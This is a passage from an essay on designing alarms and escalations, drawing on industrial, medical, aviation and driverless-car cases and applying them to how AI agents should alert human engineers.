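At the recommended 5%, about 14 of the 275 alarms would have been high priority. An operator could at least have read that many, though it still exceeds the target for a bad 10 minutes. Better ranking also wouldn't have given the operators the information they most needed, a comparison of the flow into the unit with the flow out. No display showed this, and it might have led them to the shut valve. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the regulator's summary, lists the missing overview alongside the excessive alarms. It also criticizes the attempts to keep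 the unit running when it should have been shut down, and a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed. The operators had five hours of warning, so there were probably better chances to prevent the explosion before the last 11 minutes.

A misleading valve indicator contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, so operators assumed the valve had closed. They did not stop the leak for more than two hours. An AI agent can mislead an engineer in the same way if it reports "deletion canceled" after sending the cancel command, without checking that the volume still exists.

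### Thinning out a flood

Suppose a compressor stops and the plant raises 40 alarms within a minute. Engineers have four main ways to shorten the list, and each has a different risk.

They can start by removing alarms that call for no action. If 12 of the 40 only record that backup equipment has started as it should, those 12 belong in a log, which leaves 28. Reviewing every alarm is a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant whose system is in fair shape start with the few that repeat most. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by only 26%, from about one a minute, so operators would still have received more than seven every 10 minutes.

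Next, the system can suppress alarms for the known effects of a confirmed cause. A stopped compressor always produces low flow and low pressure downstream. If 15 of the alarms are for these effects, the system can suppress them once it has confirmed that the compressor is off, which leaves 13. But a leak also lowers the pressure, and suppression could hide it. Suppression should therefore apply only while the readings stay within the range that a stopped compressor would explain, and it should end when the compressor restarts.

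Grouping is safer because it keeps every alarm available. If five of the 13 alarms concerned one distillation column, the operator could see them as a single line that opens to show all five, which would leave nine entries. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a three-day flood in which two main alarms would have been enough, and another project that cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80% by tracing faults to their causes. Software often finds such groups by looking for alarms that tend to occur together. It can wrongly group alarms from unrelated faults that happen to coincide, so someone who knows the equipment should check the groups.

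Finally, the system can delay alarms so that brief fluctuations don't trigger them. Seven of the nine entries might come from readings that cross their limits for only a second or two as the plant settles. A 10-second delay would remove these, leaving only the compressor and the column. A "deadband" keeps an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. For example, an alarm that sounds at 88% might clear only when the level falls to 86%. Delays leave the operator less time to respond, so with a one-minute delay, the tank alarm would have to be set at 87% instead of 88%.

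Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. Letting them change the alarm limits is riskier. Herdt and colleagues note that this sometimes leads to more missed events and gives operators the extra job of reconfiguring alarms.

### Quieting alarms the operator expects

All these methods use the state of the plant. Herdt and colleagues tried using the state of the operator instead, on the theory that people learn nothing new from an alarm they already expected. They used an eye tracker to guess which alarms a person expected, and made those less conspicuous. A normal alarm lit up the whole reading in yellow and chimed, while an expected one appeared only as a yellow outline, with no sound.

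The participants were 24 engineering students with little or no experience of industrial plants. On one screen they watched a simulated chemical plant and clicked on any reading they thought would set off an alarm within four seconds. On another they kept the level of a water tank between 20% and 60%. The system quieted an alarm if the student had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and the reading met a second condition. The researchers compared three versions of that condition: the reading was close to its limit, it was fluctuating a lot, or a curve fitted to the past 15 seconds predicted that it would cross the limit. In a fourth set of trials, the system quieted no alarms.

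None of the three versions significantly improved control of the tank, but students rated them as more usable than normal alarms. In the 432 trials where the system could quiet alarms, it quieted 125. The odds that students had predicted an alarm were about 3.9 times as high for those alarms as for the rest.

The system quieted 125 alarms, but students had correctly predicted only 36 of them. For the other 89, or 71%, they had given no correct sign of expecting the alarm. These counts come from a table whose labels appear to be swapped, because its totals conflict with those in three other tables, and I have read it to match them. Some students may have been too busy with the tank to click in time, so the true error rate could be lower. But alarms for fluctuating readings were quieted most often, and students predicted them no better than the others. The researchers suggest that people may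 stare at a reading because it confuses them, and recommend bringing back the full alarm if the operator does not respond. Each trial contained only one alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would help when many alarms sound at once.

### When a fleet asks the same question

AI systems can flood operators with questions as well as alarms. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the intersection for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed some cars and added to the congestion.

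Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and at about 5:55 the company suspended its service. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it also includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes.

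Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Suppose each person can answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If 154 arrive each minute, 10% too many, then after half an hour 420 are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to reach a person. A team that copes comfortably on a normal day can therefore fall behind quickly. Staffing may not have been the only problem, though. CBS News also reported that mobile coverage failed and cut cars off from their base, and more staff could not have answered those cars.

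Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is sensible for a single car to request confirmation at an unfamiliar dark signal. But during the power cut, hundreds of cars sent requests at once, and people had to answer them one at a time. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars that context and reduces the number of requests. Like alarm suppression in a process plant, this carries a risk, because a car that sends fewer requests may also fail to send one about an intersection that is dangerous for some other reason.

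### One escalation for 200 agents

A company with many AI agents could prepare for the same problem. Suppose 200 agents are cleaning up its cloud storage, and each checks a backup catalog for another copy of a volume before deleting it. Then the catalog goes down. If every agent sends its own request to the engineer on duty, and each request takes six minutes to answer, the engineer has 20 hours of work. The requests would also arrive at 20 times the peak alarm rate that plants aim to stay under.

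Instead, each agent pauses and reports to a coordinating program. The report names the volume, the check that failed and any deadline. The coordinator waits one minute in case the catalog recovers. It then queries the catalog itself, because 200 similar error messages suggest a common cause but do not prove one. It also checks with the storage system that the volumes still exist. Then it sends one message:

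> The backup catalog has been down since 2:02 p.m., so 200 agents have paused before deleting volumes because they cannot check for other copies. Of those deletions, 197 can wait, but the other three volumes will be erased automatically at 3:00 p.m. Do you want to postpone those three erasures?

The three volumes set the priority of the whole message. If the coordinator had reported only that 200 agents were waiting, the engineer might have left the message until after a meeting and lost the only copies of three sets of backups. A group should take the priority of its most urgent member, and the message should name that member separately.

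The engineer's "yes" must cover only the three postponements. If the coordinator treated it as permission for 200 deletions, one careless answer would do 200 times the damage. While the catalog is down, the coordinator adds any newly affected agents to the existing message and interrupts the engineer again only if one of them has an earlier deadline. When the catalog returns, each agent repeats its own check. Perhaps 196 find another copy and carry on. The other four find none and each send a separate request, because the right answer may differ between volumes. In total, the engineer handles five messages in about half an hour.

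The coordinator can also fail, possibly in the same outage, so an agent that gets no acknowledgment from it within a few minutes should contact the engineer directly. In the worst case the engineer gets all 200 messages, but the agents have already paused, and most of the volumes can wait while the engineer works through the messages. The three volumes with a deadline should go to the top of the list.

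## Choosing the sound, light or voice

An engineer who is looking at another screen won't see that an alert is marked high priority. The signal itself therefore has to convey, before anyone reads the message, that something is wrong, how urgent it is and, if possible, what kind of problem it is. A phone's usual notification chime conveys only that something is wrong, and not very well, because it sounds the same for a lunch invitation as for a failing database.

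Sound is better than light at getting attention. A warning light is easy to miss if it is outside the operator's field of view, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes in a study of drivers, while a sound reaches people wherever they are looking. Light is better at conveying information, because it can show where the problem is, display a symbol or text, and stay on for someone who was busy when it first appeared. But making a visual alert more conspicuous does not always help. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* reports experiments in which doing so slowed people's reactions.

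### Making a sound as urgent as the problem

A sound should seem about as urgent as the problem it stands for, a principle known as urgency mapping. To follow it, a designer needs to know what makes a sound seem urgent. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the perceived urgency of auditory warnings*, played short bursts of pulses to 12 students, who rated each burst from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most urgent sound they could imagine. The researchers then fitted the ratings to a power law:

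perceived urgency = k × (physical value)^m

The exponent m measures how strongly a feature affects urgency. It was 0.69 for the number of repetitions, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for length. Doubling the repetitions therefore made a burst seem about 61% more urgent, doubling the speed 53%, and doubling the length 40%. On the fitted curve, a two-note pattern scores about 22 when played once and about 76 when played six times.

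The direction of these effects is more dependable than the exact exponents. A 1993 experiment by the same group found exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.50 for repetition, according to Brock, Ballas and McFarlane (2005), in *Encoding urgency in legacy audio alerting systems*. By that estimate, doubling the speed makes a sound two and a half times as urgent. Hellier (1991), in *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, found that higher pitch and a harsher tone also raise urgency. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, combined several features in one set of sounds. Listeners ranked the sounds in nearly the predicted order, but some features contributed more than the calculation allowed for.

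Listeners also differ in how urgent they find the same alarm. In the study *Changes in Psychoacoustic Recognition and Brain Activity by Types of Fire Alarm*, young men tended to rate high-pitched alarms as more urgent, but young women showed no such pattern, and older adults rated every alarm as less urgent than young adults did. If a designer uses pitch alone to separate "urgent" from "routine", some listeners will probably miss the difference.

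Even a buzzer that can only be switched on and off can convey several levels of urgency. Brock and colleagues worked on a US Navy workstation with such a buzzer. For the most important messages it buzzed until the operator responded, and for all others it buzzed once for an eighth of a second. Some operators reportedly cut the buzzer's wires. The researchers composed five patterns of long and short buzzes and had ten of their colleagues rank them. The combined ranking was close to the predicted order, but individual rankings varied a good deal, so two or three well-separated levels would be safer than five.

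Urgency mapping also depends on how well the alarms are prioritized. At the Milford Haven refinery, most alarms had high priority, so even a perfectly designed "high priority" sound would have played almost constantly.

### Eight melodies that staff could not learn

Hospital alarms have run into problems when the sound also had to identify what was wrong. The international standard for medical equipment alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, sets out eight categories: cardiovascular, ventilation, oxygenation, artificial perfusion (pumping blood by machine), temperature, drug administration, equipment failure and a general alarm. From 2006, it gave each category a five-note melody.

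The melodies had the same rhythm and timbre, started on the same note and stayed within one octave. The temperature alarm began C-D-E and the cardiovascular alarm C-E-G, and listeners often confused the two, according to *Re-Sounding Alarms* (Foley, Anderson and Schutz, 2020). The paper cites studies in which nurses identified 39% of alarms and anesthesiologists 33%, and another in which only two of 14 nurses could identify the whole set.

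Nobody had tested the alarm melodies on listeners before the standards committees adopted them, according to *Making it easier to listen to clinical alarms* (Edworthy, 2023). The melodies also had to work on cheap sounders like the ones in musical birthday cards. Frank Block, who designed the melodies, later regretted them. The title of his editorial on alarms, *For if the trumpet give an uncertain sound* (Block, 2008), comes from a Bible verse about a trumpet call that nobody can interpret.

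In practice, many devices played the general melody for every kind of alarm. Most alarms sound again after about a minute, so a nurse who heard the melody a second time could not tell whether the first problem was continuing or a new one had started.

The committees asked Edworthy to lead the search for replacements. The team settled on auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for. A heartbeat signals a cardiovascular problem, one breath in and out a ventilation problem, a whistling kettle a temperature problem, and a rattling pill bottle a problem with drugs. Each icon comes with a "pointer", a burst of pulses that is faster for high priority than for medium. Because the pointer conveys the urgency, staff do not have to learn a separate sound for every combination of problem and priority.

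People who had heard each icon once could name at least 80% of them, but they were still struggling with the melodies after ten rounds of practice. The icons were also easier to locate, which matters in a room with several beds. Listeners sitting in a ring of eight loudspeakers picked the right loudspeaker 90% of the time. They were right 75% of the time when they had to do mental arithmetic with intensive-care noise playing, about as often as people who heard the old melodies in silence with no other task.

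IEC (2020) issued the amendment containing the icons on 23 July that year. Compliance with the standard is voluntary, and a device can still use the old melodies, but a device that stores two or more sets of sounds must include the icons. Edworthy found the heartbeat icon easier to learn than the churning water that stands for artificial perfusion. The oxygenation icon, a stylized drip, also sounds like water, so listeners could sometimes confuse the two, as they did the old melodies.

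### How much better icons are

*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) tested 83 volunteers online. Each volunteer learned three alarms by hearing them three times, then identified them during three simulated emergencies of about four minutes each. They also had to watch a stream of letters and press a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. This task stood in for the work that a real alarm interrupts.

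In a 2×2 experiment, half the volunteers heard icons (a breath, bubbling and a power saw that fails to start) and half heard variations on the old general melody. Within each half, some learned the sounds as the names of problems, and others as "first", "second" and "third" in order of occurrence.

| Sound | Label | Alarms identified | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | Problem | 10.5 | 2.97 seconds |
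| Icons | Order | 10.9 | 2.87 seconds |
| Tones | Problem | 9.5 | 3.37 seconds |
| Tones | Order | 9.7 | 3.82 seconds |

The published scenario contains 12 alarms, so these scores would be roughly 89% for icons and 80% for tones. Icons were also about two-thirds of a second faster. The labels made no clear difference to either measure, so numbering the problems did not make the tones work as well as the icons.

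The 83 volunteers came from a university participant pool; 75 were women, and the average age was 20. Testing them can show how easily beginners learn a new sound, but not how a nurse would do after ten years of hearing the tones, on a ward with several patients and more than three alarms. Edworthy also led the project that produced the icons, as the paper discloses. Still, anesthesiologists and nurses in an earlier simulation identified icons faster and more accurately than melodies, so the direction of the result probably holds for them.

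Testing alarm sounds on students may predict clinicians' accuracy better than their speed. Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, gave 26 clinicians and 19 students a redesigned pointer that conveyed whether blood pressure was rising or falling, and how severely. The new pointer raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, with no detectable difference between the groups. The clinicians took 0.7 seconds longer to respond than the students, perhaps because their training had made them more cautious.

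Pictures, like sounds, are easier to recognize when they have a familiar meaning. Stevens, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Designing informative warning signals*, taught 36 students four aviation warnings. For example, the sound of coughing or a picture of a skull and crossbones stood for carbon monoxide. While doing hard sums, students recognized 92% of the natural sounds and 58% of the abstract ones. For pictures, the figures were 83% and 68%.

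### Why not just use words?

A voice that says "low oxygen" needs almost no learning, and in some experiments speech has outperformed even auditory icons. The standards committee still ruled it out, because a worldwide standard would have had to choose a language, probably English, and devices at the time had trouble reproducing speech well. Patients and visitors would also have understood every alarm, which could frighten them or reveal private information.

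These objections are reasonable for a hospital but weaker elsewhere. A company whose engineers share a language and wear headphones could use speech. A voice can also convey urgency. In Weedon, Hellier and colleagues' *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, listeners rated the same signal words as more or less urgent depending on how the speaker said them.

A compromise is the "spearcon", a spoken phrase sped up until it no longer sounds like speech. It is quicker than a sentence and can stand for anything that has a name, including things with no obvious sound of their own, such as a corrupted database.

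| Sound | Example for a temperature problem | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract tones | A five-note melody | Works on simple equipment | Listeners must memorize the meaning |
| Auditory icon | A whistling kettle | Easy to learn | Some problems have no obvious sound |
| Speeded speech | "Temperature", played very fast | Can cover any named problem | Competes with words and numbers in memory |
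| Plain speech | "Temperature" | Needs almost no learning | Slower, and tied to one language |

The drawback listed for speeded speech comes from *The Impact of Different Types of Auditory Warnings on Working Memory* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2022). In this study, 72 people memorized strings of eight digits, and sometimes a warning played partway through that they had to identify afterwards. Having to identify an abstract rhythm cut the share of strings recalled perfectly from 88% to 70%, and having to identify speeded speech cut it from 85% to 67%. Auditory icons did not measurably reduce recall, and neither did any of the sounds when people could ignore them.

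An engineer holding a volume's ID number in mind could therefore forget it while working out what a chime means. The test was hard on speeded speech, however, because the researchers had compressed the phrases until most listeners could not recognize any words. In a second experiment, where people memorized positions on a grid instead of digits, only the abstract rhythms clearly did harm.

### One horn for two faults

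On 14 August 2005, Helios Airways Flight 522 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin-pressure control set to manual. Engineers had probably left it that way after a test the night before. The cabin lost pressure as the Boeing 737 climbed, and a warning horn sounded at about 12,000 feet.

On that aircraft, the same horn sounded on the ground if the pilots had not set the aircraft up correctly for takeoff, and in the air if the cabin pressure was too low. The Greek accident investigation board concluded in its 2006 report that the crew mistook the pressure warning for the takeoff warning. The captain radioed the airline to say that the takeoff configuration warning was on. The aircraft kept climbing, and within minutes lack of oxygen incapacitated the pilots. All 121 people on board died.

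The pilots had to work out what the horn meant. In principle they could, because the takeoff warning cannot sound in flight, but lack of oxygen may already have been affecting their thinking. Other signals followed, including a general caution light, but the conversation with the ground turned to the equipment's cooling system. US regulators later ordered separate warning lights for the two faults.

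Giving each fault its own sound would have been a simple remedy. The medical melodies show that people must also be able to tell the sounds apart.

### A warning that fell silent

The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 was spoken in plain words and had only one meaning. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" along with a harsh chirping sound, at one point continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot ever mentioned the warning, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

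Then the warning stopped, although the stall that would kill all 228 people on board was getting worse. The measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, where the aircraft's computers reject readings from the sensors that detect a stall. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. To anyone listening, pulling up would have seemed to end the stall and pushing down to cause it.

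It is uncertain how far this misled the pilots, because they may never have taken in the warning. The rule that silenced it was meant to prevent false alarms, which was sensible because the sensors are unreliable in a weak airflow. The mistake was to let silence mean both "no stall" and "no usable data". Because people rely on silence, a monitor should signal when it loses its data. If a company's dashboard shows a red mark beside an AI agent that is about to delete something, and the connection to the agent drops, the mark should change to "status unknown" instead of disappearing.

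### Alarms that people do not hear

The BEA considered the possibility that the crew had not identified the stall warning, partly because another alert was sounding at the same time. Experiments make this plausible. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais and colleagues, 2014), 28 pilots each made two simulated landings with an alarm, one of which also involved a dangerous sudden change in the wind. All the pilots noticed the alarm in the calm landing, but 11 failed to report it or respond properly in the difficult one. Psychologists use the term "inattentional deafness" for this failure to register an audible sound when the brain is too busy with something else.

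Cummins, Lindstead and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions*, found no such effect. Their 20 students detected faint alerts in recorded truck noise just as well while doing a letter-matching task like the one in Edworthy's experiment, but their performance on the letter task fell.

Expectation may explain the difference. The students knew that alerts were coming, often several a minute, and were listening for them, while the pilots were trying to land. Pilots who had already encountered the alarm in the calm landing also did better, and only three of them missed it afterwards. An engineer who gets one serious escalation a month is more like the unprepared pilots, and might benefit from hearing the alert sound in a drill beforehand.

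It is harder to say how often this happens at work. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* cites a 2017 survey of medical incidents and near-misses linked to monitor and equipment alarms. The alarm had sounded in about 40% of these cases. Staff may have failed to hear it, but they may also have been out of earshot, mistaken it for another sound or decided that it was false.

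### Why familiar warnings fade

Habituation weakens even warnings that are always true and that people notice at first, because the brain responds less to things it has already seen.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people computer security warnings while a scanner measured their brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that. It fell less for warnings that changed their appearance each time.

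Lower brain activity is not necessarily a problem, because recognizing a familiar picture may take less effort. The group's later work is more persuasive because it also measured what people did. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues scanned people over a five-day working week and found that their attention partly recovered overnight. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing.

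Changing a warning's appearance helps for at least three weeks. It could help less after a year, once people have become used to the changes. It also cannot make up for an unclear message, because a person who reads "Potential issue detected" carefully still doesn't learn what the issue is.

Habituation to one signal can also carry over to similar ones. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance and colleagues found that people who had become used to everyday notifications also paid less attention to a security warning that resembled those notifications.

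### Escalations that all look alike

This is a particular problem for AI agents, whose escalations often appear in the same chat window as their other messages. The storage agent's question about the customers' backups might have the same typeface, box and chime as the 50 progress reports before it. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after answering 50 or more prompts, and habituation could be one reason, since its prompt looked like all the others.

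The simplest remedy is to make routine messages less noticeable. Progress reports can go into a silent log, which leaves the chime for messages that need a person. Requests for a decision and requests to take over could then have clearly different colors and symbols. Engineers would probably need to learn only two sounds, rather than one for each of the four kinds of message. One would mean "needs an answer today", and a faster, repeating one would mean "needs an answer now".

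Under this scheme, the storage agent's request would begin with the slower sound and change to the faster one if the volume turned out to have an erasure deadline. An auditory icon, such as the breaking plate that interface designers have used for deleting a file, would be a bad choice for this message because an engineer who heard it might think the volume was already gone.

Changing how these requests look to slow habituation conflicts with keeping their meaning stable. If red means "urgent" on Monday and blue means it on Tuesday, the engineer has to relearn the code. The software should therefore keep the colors, symbols and sounds that carry meaning fixed, and vary only features that carry no meaning, such as the border or the picture beside the text. The buttons should also stay in place, since an engineer used to finding "refuse" on the left could otherwise approve a deletion by accident.

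## Telling the operator what to do without ambiguity

Sounds and colors can get an engineer to look at a message, but the words must make clear what to do next. Failures to do this are unusually well documented in airliners, because designers replaced one spoken command with another and radar recordings show how pilots responded.

### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is an airliner's last defense against a midair collision. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. First it announces "traffic, traffic". If a collision still looks possible, usually with 25 to 30 seconds left, a voice gives the pilots an instruction, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". They should start to respond within five seconds, even if an air traffic controller has told them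 to do something else.

In version 7.0, which Europe required from 2000, one of these advisories was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some climbed or descended faster. *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reports as many as 23 wrong responses a year. In its example, an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute. The advisory requires the pilots to reduce this to 1,000, but they increase it to 4,500 and pass 350 feet from another aircraft.

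EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from Europe's air traffic organization, points out that the "adjust" advisory was the only one that did not make clear which maneuver the pilots should perform. "Adjust" can mean either more or less, and the advisory covered four target rates of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 0 feet a minute. The voice did not give the number, so the pilots had to find it on an instrument, where a green band marked the correct rate. If the danger grew, the system could issue several of these advisories in quick succession, and the pilots would hear the same words each time even though the target had changed.

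Even pilots who understood the phrase could cause a new conflict by obeying it. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute and is cleared only to 21,000 feet. The advisory tells the pilots to slow the climb to 500 feet a minute. They follow the green band, keep climbing past 21,000 feet, and set off a "climb" advisory in the aircraft above them.

European pilots also heard this advisory more than any other. According to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), it made up nearly two-thirds of the total, mainly because aircraft often level off just 1,000 feet apart. European specialists told the magazine that retraining alone had not solved the problem. That isn't surprising, since a pilot rarely hears any advisory and has only seconds to remember what a vague one means.

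### Testing the replacement

Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The target vertical speed is now always zero, and pilots level off on every flight, so they already know the maneuver. Europe required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015.

Some officials wanted more evidence first. In December 2008, John Marksteiner of the US Federal Aviation Administration asked whether refitting aircraft was worth the cost, or whether regulators could instead explain the old phrase better and train pilots to follow it.

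Simulations could answer only part of this. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) examined about 8.4 million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, many designed to push the system to its limits. An encounter counted as a failure if the aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Switching to "Level off" prevented 60 failures and caused 17. The benefit came from encounters where one pilot ignored the advisory or one aircraft had no TCAS. A stronger first instruction often helped the system detect sooner that a pilot was not responding and give the other pilot a better instruction in time.

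European researchers also replayed 81 of the old advisories from six months of traffic around Boston to check whether an aircraft leveling off early would conflict with a third aircraft. They found no such conflicts.

The simulated pilots in Chludzinski's study either followed each advisory perfectly or ignored it, so none of them turned the wrong way, the mistake that had prompted the change. The study therefore tested the new maneuver, and its results would have been the same with any spoken wording.

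### How pilots responded to "Level off"

Soon after the new phrase was introduced, some pilots who were climbing responded to it by descending, and some who were descending responded by climbing, sometimes at significant rates, according to ACAS II Bulletin's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014). This could bring them into conflict with another aircraft. The bulletin doesn't give the number of cases, and at the time no more than about 20% of the aircraft that needed the new version had it.

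Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) later produced better figures in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, of which 759 were "Level off". The table combines their results for climbing and descending aircraft, using the stricter of their two scoring methods.

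| Response to "Level off" | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 63% | 64% |
| Too weak | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Opposite | 42% | 19% | 11% |
| Excessive | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| Advisories still active | 759 | 695 | 624 |

Most of the 42% figure for opposite responses comes from the scoring method. Many of these aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute when the advisory sounded. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then slows the climb or descent at the expected rate reduces it by only about 1,450 feet a minute by the eighth second. An aircraft that was climbing at 2,100 feet a minute is then still climbing at about 650, so the strict method counts a correct response as opposite.

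The second method allows for this by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with its vertical speed when the advisory began. By that measure, only one of the 759 responses was opposite after eight seconds, which suggests that the new phrase conveys the direction well. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 23 errors a year for the old phrase, because that figure came from different monitoring and I know of no total from which to calculate an error rate. The maneuver changed along with the wording, so some of the improvement may be due to the simpler target.

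Excessive responses are a more persistent problem. For this advisory, "excessive" means the aircraft passed through level flight and started moving the other way, as the bulletin described in 2014. The share of excessive responses after 12 seconds is about the same under the second method as under the strict one. The figures don't show how far each aircraft overshot, so some may have been minor cases.

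"Level off" also has a second meaning. Pilots normally level off at the altitude a controller has assigned, but the advisory means they should do it immediately. Training material has to explain the difference. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait for the assigned altitude, which might explain why many responses started weak and grew stronger a few seconds later.

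Clear wording does not guarantee a good response. "Climb" and "Descend" are plain instructions, yet after eight seconds pilots were fully following only 24% of these advisories by the stricter measure and 31% by the other. In most of the remaining cases, pilots responded too weakly or not at all, rather than in the wrong direction. The study did not investigate why. These maneuvers take the aircraft further from its planned path, and some pilots may have thought that they could see the other aircraft and didn't need to move.

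Pilots can still get the direction wrong. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a descending crew who heard "Level off" and instead descended faster, reaching 2,700 feet a minute. They passed the other aircraft with 1,035 feet of vertical separation and learned of their mistake only from the investigation. Some Airbus aircraft reduce the risk of overreaction by flying the advisory automatically, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022).

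### Where the danger is, or where to go

A message can name a direction and still be ambiguous. If a car's warning system says "left", the driver might think the danger is on the left or that the left lane is clear.

Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested both meanings on 48 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 60 mph in the middle of three lanes, then the screens went blank for at least four seconds. When the view returned, a stationary vehicle blocked the lane ahead and a truck occupied the lane to one side. The drivers had three seconds to steer into the free lane.

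The drivers heard a recorded voice just before the view returned or at the same moment. In one session, "Left" and "Right" indicated the free lane. In the other, they indicated the lane with the truck, so the driver had to steer the opposite way. In a third of the trials in each session, the voice said only "Look".

| Spoken warning | Time to first steer | First steer in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
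| Direction of the free lane | 0.51 seconds | 94% |
| Direction of the truck | 0.55 seconds | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 seconds | 86% |

Either kind of direction was much better than "Look". At 60 mph, steering 0.4 seconds sooner means steering about 11 meters earlier. Drivers reacted slightly faster when the word pointed to the free lane, and they found that session less demanding, probably because they could do what the voice said. The advantage over "Look" was larger when the word came before the view returned, so it might be smaller for a driver who can already see the road.

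These results do not show that the two meanings are interchangeable. The researchers explained each meaning beforehand, gave the drivers 12 practice trials and kept the two meanings in separate sessions. In ordinary life, someone who has learned one meaning might rent a car that uses the other. "Steer left" or "truck on left" would remove the doubt by adding a word or two.

If an AI agent sends an engineer an alert that reads "Database B", the engineer can't tell whether database B has failed or is the backup to switch to. Changing the alert to "Switch to database B" makes the required action clear.

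### DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION

Many labels and signs start with a signal word that marks the level of the hazard. The American standard for safety signs, ANSI Z535, defines three of them for injuries:

- DANGER: the hazard will cause death or serious injury if people do not avoid it.
- WARNING: the hazard could cause death or serious injury.
- CAUTION: the hazard could cause minor or moderate injury.

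DANGER and WARNING therefore cover equally severe injuries but differ in how likely those injuries are. A fourth word, NOTICE, covers risks such as property damage.

Most people don't know these definitions. In a 1994 experiment, Michael Wogalter and colleagues asked 135 people to rate household products from their labels, telling them it was market research. Participants rated products as more hazardous when the label carried a signal word. They distinguished between words as far apart as NOTE and DANGER, but not reliably between CAUTION and WARNING, although designers use CAUTION for a minor injury and WARNING for a possible death.

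The order also varies between fields. In an airliner cockpit, a "warning" is the highest level of alert and calls for immediate action, while a "caution" allows the crew to act a little later. On a chain saw, "warning" is the second level and refers to possible injury rather than how soon to act.

Signal words still help get attention, but a company should not expect engineers to infer much from the difference between two of them. Under the American standard, losing the customers' backups would rate only a NOTICE, which seems far too mild, because nobody would get hurt. An engineer would learn more from "Answer by 6 p.m." than from any of the standard's four signal words.

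### MALFUNCTION 54

Some messages don't make clear what they mean or what the operator should do. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

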